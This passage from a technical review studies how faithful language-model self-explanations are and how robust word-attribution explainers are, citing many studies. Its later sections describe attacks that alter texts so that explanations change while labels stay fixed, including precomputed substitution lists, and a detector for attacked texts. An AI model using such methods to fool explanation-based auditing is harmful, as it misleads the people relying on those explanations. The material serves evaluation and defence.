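| Highest gradient saliency | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Marked by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| All | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

Two of the three models named words that did worse than random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the tester masked fewer words. The training may also have damaged the explanations, since the overlap between Llama 3's words and those that people marked fell from 43% to 30%. On about 100 medical biographies, which Llama 3 already classified well without training, the words it named gave a flip rate of 36.9%, compared with 28.8% for the best gradient explainer and 4.5% for random words. These results don't support a general rule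 that gradients explain a model better than its own account does.

### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

In the second test, the tester asks the model for the smallest edit that would change its answer, then submits the edited text in a new session. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects a job applicant. When asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer "yes", it changes a biology degree to one in computer science. If the model accepts the edited CV, the explanation passes.

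In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using film reviews and e-SNLI. The flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. When the prompt told a model to identify the key words before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to people's choices, which readers would probably have preferred, but the explanations were less faithful because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

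Drastic edits can easily produce a high flip rate. Rewriting a review as its opposite will nearly always change the label, but it won't show which words mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues report that edited texts stayed close to the originals, but this is a weak check on long reviews, because changing 20 words in a 500-word review leaves 96% of it intact even if changing one word would have been enough to flip the label.

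To find the smallest sufficient edit, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used inputs simple enough to try every possibility. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000, which gives 1,920 combinations. If *z* is the original input, *z′* the model's edit and *z*ₘ the nearest input that changes the answer, the excess distance is

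$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_m)$$

where *d* runs from 0 to 1. Without a request for small edits, OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time on all three tasks, but its average excess distance was between 0.16 and 0.50. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases.

When asked for the smallest edit, the models made the opposite error. Across seven models, the share of edits in the income task that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Over all three tasks, the models found a smallest sufficient edit only 15% of the time. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found no case where the model tried to predict its own answer to the edited input; it treated the task as a question about some other classifier.

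### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

The first two tests use the explanation to choose the edit. The insertion test of Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, works the other way round:

1. Record the model's answer to the original text.
2. Insert a word or short phrase, and keep trying until the answer changes.
3. Ask for an explanation of the new answer.
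4. Mark the explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the insertion.

In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", meaning the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention colour.

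Atanasova and colleagues trained small T5 models to give answers and explanations on three datasets. They then looked for words that would change a model's answer when inserted into the text, using a trained editor model and random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two methods changed the answer for 57% to 67% of texts. For 31% to 59% of all texts, they found an insertion that changed the answer but that the explanation did not mention.

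These percentages depend on how many insertions are tried. Each text was tested with 16, and more would probably have revealed more failures. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 insertions written by a GPT model, so its rates aren't directly comparable. An explanation can also pass just by repeating the whole input, which always includes the inserted word. It can fail despite being correct if the insertion made the model rely on a different part of the text and the explanation names that part.

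Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural texts. They replaced them with real records that differ in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. Five other models predicted how the tested model would answer the second record, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

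$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain, so a rise from 70% to 78% scores 0.08/0.30, or 27%. Scores for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that the other models lack.

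This is the best evidence in favour of self-explanations, but they can still mislead. For 6% to 15% of the record pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In a dilemma about a car that must hit one of two groups, GPT-5.2 let four men die and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the testers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve.

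### Self-explanations against post-hoc explainers on ten datasets

Few studies compare self-explanations directly with explainers that edit the input. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues did so in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (*Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*, 2026) for entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They use "post-hoc" only for external explainers. The last three columns of the table give each model's F1 score for matching, where 1 is perfect.

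| Dataset | Test pairs | Attributes | Words per record | Llama 3.1 8B | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy | 1,916 | 3 | 59 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| BeerAdvo-RateBeer | 91 | 4 | 26 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fodors-Zagats | 189 | 6 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walmart-Amazon | 2,049 | 5 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Amazon-Google | 2,293 | 3 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Cameras | 1,100 | 7 | 229 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
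| Watches | 1,100 | 7 | 193 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Fictional books | 317 | 5 | 35 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Fictional car parts | 163 | 8 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| FakER | 350 | 210 | 776 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Teofili and colleagues made the last three datasets themselves, so the models can't have seen them in training. FakER is a stress test with an unusually large number of attributes (record fields such as model or price).

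The models returned an answer, a score for each attribute or word, and an edit that would reverse the answer. Their explanations were compared with those of three external explainers. LEMON adapts LIME to pairs of records. CERTA copies values from other records until the answer changes and gives high scores to the attributes involved in most of the changes. MINUN searches for a short series of word edits that reverses the answer.

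To measure stability, Teofili and colleagues requested each explanation with three prompts: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. Kendall's correlation between the resulting attribute rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. They did not run this test on the external explainers. The closest comparison is how well a ranking of attributes agrees with one built from the scores of their words. For self-explanations, this correlation was often close to zero. For CERTA it was higher but still low, averaging 0.15 on ChatGPT-5, 0.21 on Llama and 0.35 on Claude.

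Faithfulness here is the area under the curve of F1 scores as the tester removes the highest-ranked features, so a lower value is better. Validity is the share of proposed edits that reverse the answer. The right-hand column includes Ellmer, a hybrid method.

| Measure | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, attributes | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, words | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
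| Validity, attributes | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |
| Validity, words | generally lower | 0.67–1 |

The average gap in faithfulness between a self-explanation and an external explainer ranged from 0.048 to 0.247. All the differences were statistically significant, but the evaluation favours the external explainers. CERTA scored a perfect 1 for validity on every dataset because it proposes only edits that it has already tested and found to reverse the answer, while the models had one attempt and could not check it. Letting the models test an edit and try again would be fairer. The faithfulness comparison also lacks a random baseline, which matters because a model that answers "no match" whenever fields are missing gets an F1 of zero whichever fields the tester removes.

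A self-explanation can also contradict itself by giving high scores to some attributes but proposing changes to others. In the paper's table, the changed attributes held 72% to 78% of the total score for ChatGPT-5 and 28% to 43% for Claude. The paper's text describes Claude as the more consistent of the two, so either the table or the text probably has the names reversed. For individual words, the changed words held no more than 25% of the total score for any model.

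Asking the models how they had calculated their scores didn't help. ChatGPT-5 usually described LIME, with formulas, although in some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama's account varied between records.

### Ellmer

Ellmer uses self-explanations to decide where an external explainer should look:

1. Ask the model for a self-explanation with each of the three prompts.
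2. Take the *k* highest-scoring features from each, and keep the *k* that appear most often. *k* is half the number of attributes, or five for words.
3. If the scores of the chosen features add up to less than 0.5, increase *k* and choose again.
4. Run CERTA, LEMON or MINUN, but let it edit only those features.

This saves model calls because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features, from 31 with five attributes to 1,023 with ten. On average, the CERTA version of Ellmer came within 0.01 of CERTA on faithfulness and matched its perfect validity. The paper's abstract reports a cost saving of up to a factor of ten, but its results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. Across all 60 conditions, the external explainers had a small but statistically significant advantage in quality.

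Ellmer needs the self-explanations to include the decisive features near the top, which is much easier than ranking them correctly. But it never tests a feature that all three self-explanations leave out, so if a model relied on a customer's nationality and never listed it, Ellmer would miss it too. Also testing a few randomly chosen features would give Ellmer some chance of finding such cases.

### Variation with no edit at all

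A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it can give different explanations of the same text. *LIFT* (2025) asked a model trained to predict truck-driving risk to rank the causes ten times. At a temperature of 1.0, the order of some causes varied between runs. Lowering the temperature towards zero, which reduces the randomness, made the order more stable.

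The model's answer can also vary between runs. Suppose a model calls an unedited review positive in 90% of runs and negative in 10%. Two independent runs then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a tester would record an 18% flip rate even without editing the review. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that, because of this variation, a single run can't establish whether an explanation is faithful.

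A tester can control much of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, as Teofili and colleagues did. They also repeated every experiment five times, and their average scores varied by less than 5%, though individual explanations may still have changed between runs. Some models don't let testers change the temperature, such as o3, which had a fixed temperature of 1 in the 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues. Zero may also differ from the temperature that users get. A tester can instead keep the normal temperature and measure the noise floor with repeat runs on the unedited text, as for LIME.

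Noise doesn't explain every failure. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for a Llama model, and 91% of the model's failed edits still failed under every wording.

Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. A tester can avoid this by recording the answer before mentioning an explanation.

### What the redaction marker gives away

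A redaction marker shows the model where words were removed. The question in the worked example also mentions the marker and offers "unknown" as an answer, and prompts in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) still do both. A model may therefore answer "unknown" because the text looks censored, even if enough evidence remains. It may also guess the missing words from the rest of the sentence and keep its answer.

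Madsen and colleagues checked part of this by leaving out the announcement. This hardly changed Llama 2's accuracy, but they measured it on the original texts, which had no redactions. They also argue that markers do no harm, because the results were similar when the model did the redacting. But both versions contain the marker, so any effect it has would be present in both.

The most useful control is to redact the same number of random words with the same marker. If redacting the named words produces "unknown" in 60% of texts and redacting random words does so in 45%, only the 15-point difference supports the explanations. Repeating the test without the announcement, and again with the words deleted instead of redacted, would show how much the wording and the marker contribute to the "unknown" answers. Proposed edits and insertions avoid the marker because they leave ordinary text. These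 controls work on averages over many texts, so if the model answers "unknown" to one redacted review, the tester still can't tell whether it lacked the evidence or reacted to the marker.

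## Explanations in live systems: time limits, model calls and attackers

A search for edits that overturn an explanation may work in the laboratory but be impossible against a live service. A laboratory tester has a copy of the model, sees every explanation and can try thousands of versions of a text before reporting the worst one. A job applicant usually submits a CV once and never sees the explanation that the recruiter receives. Time also limits which explanation methods the company can use, because a method that needs thousands of model calls can't put an explanation on the recruiter's screen within a second.

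What an attacker can do depends largely on what the service sends back.

| The service returns | The attacker can |
|---|---|
| label, probabilities and explanation | run the search with one request per version of the text |
| label and probabilities | run the search, but must guess the explainer and pay for every call it makes |
| label only | check that the label is the same, and estimate the explanation only crudely |
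| nothing | prepare edits on another model and hope that they work |

The ranking step in TextExplanationFooler, the search by Ivankay and colleagues, replaces words with all-zero embeddings. An attacker who can only send text cannot do this and would have to delete each word instead, which might change the ranking.

### Counting the calls for a 45-word text

The news items in their experiments average 45 words. Leave-one-out explains a text of that length with 46 model calls, while LIME makes 5,000 by default. The search needs one explanation of the original, one for each blanked word, and up to 15 for each word's synonyms:

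$$1 + 45 + 45 \times 15 = 721$$

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), Kernel SHAP took 3.47 seconds to explain BERT's prediction for a restaurant review on a data-centre GPU. It used 200 damaged copies of the review, so each copy took about 17 milliseconds. The times below are rough estimates that use this figure and assume the model calls run one after another.

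| Task | Explanations | Leave-one-out | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one text | 1 | 46 calls, 0.8 seconds | 5,000 calls, 85 seconds |
| Search, first four words replaced | 106 | 4,876 calls, 83 seconds | 530,000 calls, 2.5 hours |
| Search, every synonym of every word | 721 | 33,166 calls, 9 minutes | 3.6 million calls, 17 hours |

The last row gives the maximum number of calls for this search. Its filters for stop words and parts of speech remove some candidates, and it needs only one call to reject a synonym that changes the label. With a limit of 10% on replacements, it could finish after four words, as in the middle row. A search that tried combinations of synonyms could need well over 721 calls.

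If the service returns an explanation with every answer, the attacker sends at most 721 requests and the company makes the 33,166 calls. A cap on requests per user would slow the attack and save the company money, and hundreds of nearly identical texts from one account should be easy to spot. Ivankay and colleagues' later search, TransformerExplanationAttack, generates substitutes for several words at once. This reduces the attacker's computation, but the service still has to explain every candidate.

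### Edits prepared on another model

An attacker can avoid most of these calls by running the search on a similar model and sending only the result to the service. Ivankay and colleagues tested this by taking edits that worked against one model and explainer and applying them to others. With about 10% of the words replaced, the best transferred edits lowered the Pearson correlation between explanations by roughly 0.4 more than random synonyms did. They were much less effective than edits found by searching on the target.

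They also built lists of substitutions in advance, as follows:

1. Run the full search on half of the test texts, for every model and explainer.
2. For each word that the search replaced, record its most common substitute and how often the search replaced it.
3. Sort the words by that count.
4. For a new text, go down the list and replace each word that occurs in it, until the limit on replacements is reached.

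The list for film reviews replaces "good" with "decent", "great" with "whopping" and "film" with "cine". An attacker can use it without any model calls. Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the lists reduce the correlation between explanations, but they show the size of the effect only in graphs. They also built the lists from edits pooled across all their models, apparently including the ones they then tested, so the results may overstate how well the lists work on a model the attacker has never seen.

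An attacker who never calls the model can't check that an edit leaves the label unchanged. The same list turns "bad" into "wicked", which a classifier could label as praise. If the label changes, the attack on the explanation has failed without the attacker knowing. Transferred edits have the same weakness, although the attacker has at least checked the label on a similar model. These methods are more dangerous when a service handles many texts and the attacker needs only some edits to work than when the attacker cares about a single decision.

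### The cost of a more stable explanation

Zhang and colleagues at Workday propose three tiers of model for companies that have to explain their decisions. Leave-one-out needs 46 calls for a 45-word text, so the last column below multiplies each tier's relative cost by 46 to give the equivalent number of BERT calls.

| Proposed use | Model | Average flip rate | Cost relative to BERT | Cost of one explanation in BERT calls |
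|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, for information only | BERT and RoBERTa | 0.470 | 1 | 46 |
| Customer-facing | decoders, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.149 | 64 | 2,944 |
| Audit and compliance | decoder, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 636 | 29,256 |

The models proposed for real-time use have the least stable explanations, if word positions and ties have not distorted the flip rates. One explanation from the largest model takes almost as much computation as a full search against BERT.

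The cost figures look like estimates from model size, since 7 billion parameters is 64 times BERT's 110 million and 70 billion is 636 times. Zhang and colleagues say the multiplier includes the extra calls for leave-one-out, but every tier needs those calls, so they cancel out. Actual bills would depend on the hardware and the length of the prompt. The 46 calls don't depend on each other, so a company with enough hardware can run them at the same time and wait little longer than for one call, though it still pays for all 46.

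A company can reduce the number of model calls by explaining fewer decisions. Zhang and colleagues accept that leave-one-out may require too much computation to run on every text, and recommend it for testing before deployment and for selected audits. For 45-word texts, explaining one in a hundred reduces the average from 46 calls per text to 1.45. Using BERT for the decisions and the 70-billion-parameter model for the explanations would not avoid the trade-off, because the explanations would describe the larger model rather than BERT.

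### Faster explainers

Using fewer altered copies of the text makes a sampling explainer faster, but the explanation soon becomes mostly noise. Yang, Yin and colleagues explained a BERT model's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds for each. With 200 copies, two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same review shared on average only about one of their top five words.

They instead train a second, BERT-based network to predict the scores directly from the text. It learns from careful Shapley estimates, which they compute using 25 random orderings of the words in each training text. The table gives Spearman correlations for the reviews.

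| Explainer | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the careful estimates | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 copies | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 copies | 0.16 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 copies | 0.37 | 0.51 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 copies | 0.63 | 0.70 | 123 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 0.84 | 184 |
| Trained network | 1 | 0.61 | under 0.05 |

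The trained network always gives the same scores for the same text, so its noise floor is zero. But it is only moderately accurate. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, its agreement with the careful estimates was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 copies. Retraining the network on the same data with a new random seed also changes its explanations, and those from two such versions had a correlation of about 0.76. A company that updates its explainer could therefore give a customer a different reason for an unchanged decision.

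The training is worthwhile only if it saves more time later than it takes. About 5,000 training texts were enough for good results, but explaining them at 184 seconds each takes more than ten days on one chip. A company would need a new set of explanations for each classifier it wants to explain.

Yang, Yin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations survive edits to the text. They might survive very well simply because the network never calls the classifier when it explains a new text. It relies on patterns in the training explanations, such as the importance of emotional words in reviews, much like a more sophisticated version of the explainer that marks every word of praise on a list. It therefore cannot detect when the classifier handles a particular review in an unusual way. The researchers also tried a compromise that starts from the network's scores and adds a few random orderings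 with real calls to the classifier. With two orderings, agreement on the reviews rose from 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orderings alone.

A fast explainer also speeds up attacks. The search with 721 explanations would need 721 runs of the trained network and 721 of the classifier, instead of 33,166 calls. It would take less than a minute.

Single-pass explainers were first developed for data other than text. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced one that learns to estimate Shapley values, but when Yang, Yin and colleagues adapted it to text, its agreement with the careful estimates was only 0.18 on the reviews. They could use only 32 damaged copies per training text, so a version trained with more copies might do better.

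For decoders, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the attention weights that the model has already computed. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and some heads reflect what the model uses better than others do. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head. The score of a word or sentence *s* is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

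where *a* is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* pays to *s* while the model writes its answer, and θ is the head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, they removed random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. This took about 64,000 model runs. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, computing an explanation then took less than half the time of one run, while methods that remove text from each new example needed at least 32 runs for similar quality. At that rate, the training pays for itself after about 2,000 explanations.

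AT2 has an advantage over the network that reads only the text, because its scores depend on what the model did with that text. But it needs access to the attention weights, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't use it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by how well they predicted the effect of removing text, which doesn't show whether a typo would change the scores.

### Detecting attacked texts as they arrive

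Masking can also help a service defend itself. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, mask words in each incoming text to detect whether someone has altered it to fool the classifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Average the model's final internal vectors to get one vector, *e*(*T*), for the whole text *T*.
2. Rank the words by the size of their gradients.
3. Mask each of the top 20 words in turn, and measure how far the vector moves.
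4. Give the movements and the gradient scores, in the order of the words, to a small recurrent network that labels the text as normal or attacked.

The movement for word *k* is a cosine distance,

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e(T)\cdot e(T_k)}{\lVert e(T)\rVert\,\lVert e(T_k)\rVert}$$

where *T*ₖ is the text with that word masked. The average was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for normal ones. Tuck and Verma attribute the difference to the altered words, which they expect to be unusually sensitive. But when they masked random words, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013, almost the same ratio. The attacked text as a whole seems to be less stable, whichever word the detector masks.

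The tests of the detector covered two encoders (RoBERTa and DeBERTa), three datasets and three attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. The table shows detection accuracy averaged over the models and datasets. It also includes a rival detector that measures how sharply the model's error rises near the text.

| Attack | GPS, gradient ranking | GPS, random words | Rival detector |
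|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 71% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 89% | 78% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 83% | 85% |

Choosing words by gradient adds about 10 percentage points, so the ranking helps the detector, although it barely affects the average movement. Tuck and Verma claim accuracy above 85%, but the 18 individual results range from 75.5% to 96.8%, and the five below 85% are all against BERT-Attack. When a detector trained only on DeepWordBug was tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 score fell from 0.943 to 0.649. Its performance usually fell less when the dataset or the model changed.

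The method is fast enough for many live services. With 20 masked words, it needs 21 ordinary model runs and one gradient computation, fewer than leave-one-out needs for a 45-word text. With five masked words, it kept over 98% of its performance. The company running the service needs access to the model's internals and a supply of attacked texts for training.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Half of the test texts were attacked, a far higher share than in normal traffic. Suppose one text in 1,000 is attacked and the detector's average accuracy of 88.5% holds for both attacked and unattacked texts. Among 100,000 texts, it would catch about 89 of the 100 attacks and raise nearly 11,500 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine. A company could use the alerts to decide which texts get a slower check, but not to reject texts.

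It is also unclear whether the detector would catch attacks on explanations. Tuck and Verma used only attacks that changed the label, and they argue that such texts lie close to the boundary between labels, where the model is unstable. An attack on an explanation leaves the label unchanged and often preserves most of the model's confidence. In the earlier example where TextExplanationFooler replaced "excitement" with "arousal", the model's confidence was still 99%. Running the detector on texts like this one would test whether it catches them.

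### When a weak attack passes for robustness

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, provide a clear case of a failed search that says little about robustness, although their data are tables of numbers describing web addresses and network traffic. They summarise a classifier's robustness by its average accuracy as the permitted change to the input grows from zero to ε_max:

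$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

One of their classifiers, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its accuracy on phishing addresses was 0.981 without an attack. Its robustness score was 0.980 under an attack called ZOO, but only 0.362 under another called Square Attack.

ZOO estimates gradients by changing each input slightly and observing the output. A decision tree's output stays constant until an input crosses one of its thresholds, so most slight changes have no effect and ZOO moves in an almost random direction. Square Attack tries larger random changes and keeps those that help. It needed only 150 calls, while ZOO made 980 for each size of change. Giving ZOO more calls didn't improve it on this dataset. The average gap between the two attacks was 0.53 to 0.58 on all four datasets and varied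 little between random seeds.

Rajhans and Khawarev also report that the SHAP explanations drifted under ZOO even though XGBoost's labels held. Their stability index is

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}} \frac{D(\varepsilon)}{D(\varepsilon_{max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

where *D* is the average change in the SHAP scores. XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159, which they take as a sign of substantial drift. The index can't show that, because it divides the drift by its own final value. If the drift grows in a straight line, the index is 0.5 whether the final change is 0.001 or 1. On one dataset this made XGBoost look more stable than a random forest (0.176 against 0.093), although its raw drift was about ten times as large. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge the problem, but the raw figures don't settle the comparison either, since the two models' SHAP scores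 are in different units.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) measures how attacks change explanations more directly, using financial data. The cosine similarity between SHAP scores before and after an attack fell, while the model's overall performance changed by only a few percentage points.

A tester who cuts a search from 721 explanations to 50 to stay within a service's limits may miss failures and wrongly conclude that the explanations are robust. It helps to run two different kinds of search and confirm that both succeed on a model whose explanations are known to be fragile.

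### What EU law requires

Zhang and colleagues give a legal reason for preferring stable explanations. They write that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to provide "consistent and auditable" explanations. The two articles of the Act that deal most directly with explaining a system's output don't support this wording.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. It doesn't require a word-level explanation of each decision, or require that an explanation stay the same when the input contains a typo.

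*Article 86* gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention consistency. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part.

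The two articles also apply from different dates. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act's duties. Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections that contain Article 13 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain because the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed.

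Unstable explanations could still cause legal trouble. If a company runs LIME twice on the same rejected application and gets two different reasons, the applicant can fairly ask whether either is meaningful. The applicant has a weaker complaint if the explanation changes after someone edits the application, because Article 86 is about the decision the company actually made. Faithfulness matters more here than stability, because a stable but wrong explanation doesn't describe the main elements of the decision.

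Article 86 also leaves room for slower methods, because it gives people a right to obtain an explanation but doesn't explicitly require the explanation to arrive with the decision. A company could decide in real time and take minutes to produce an explanation when someone asks for one, if it has kept the text, the exact version of the model and the explainer's settings.
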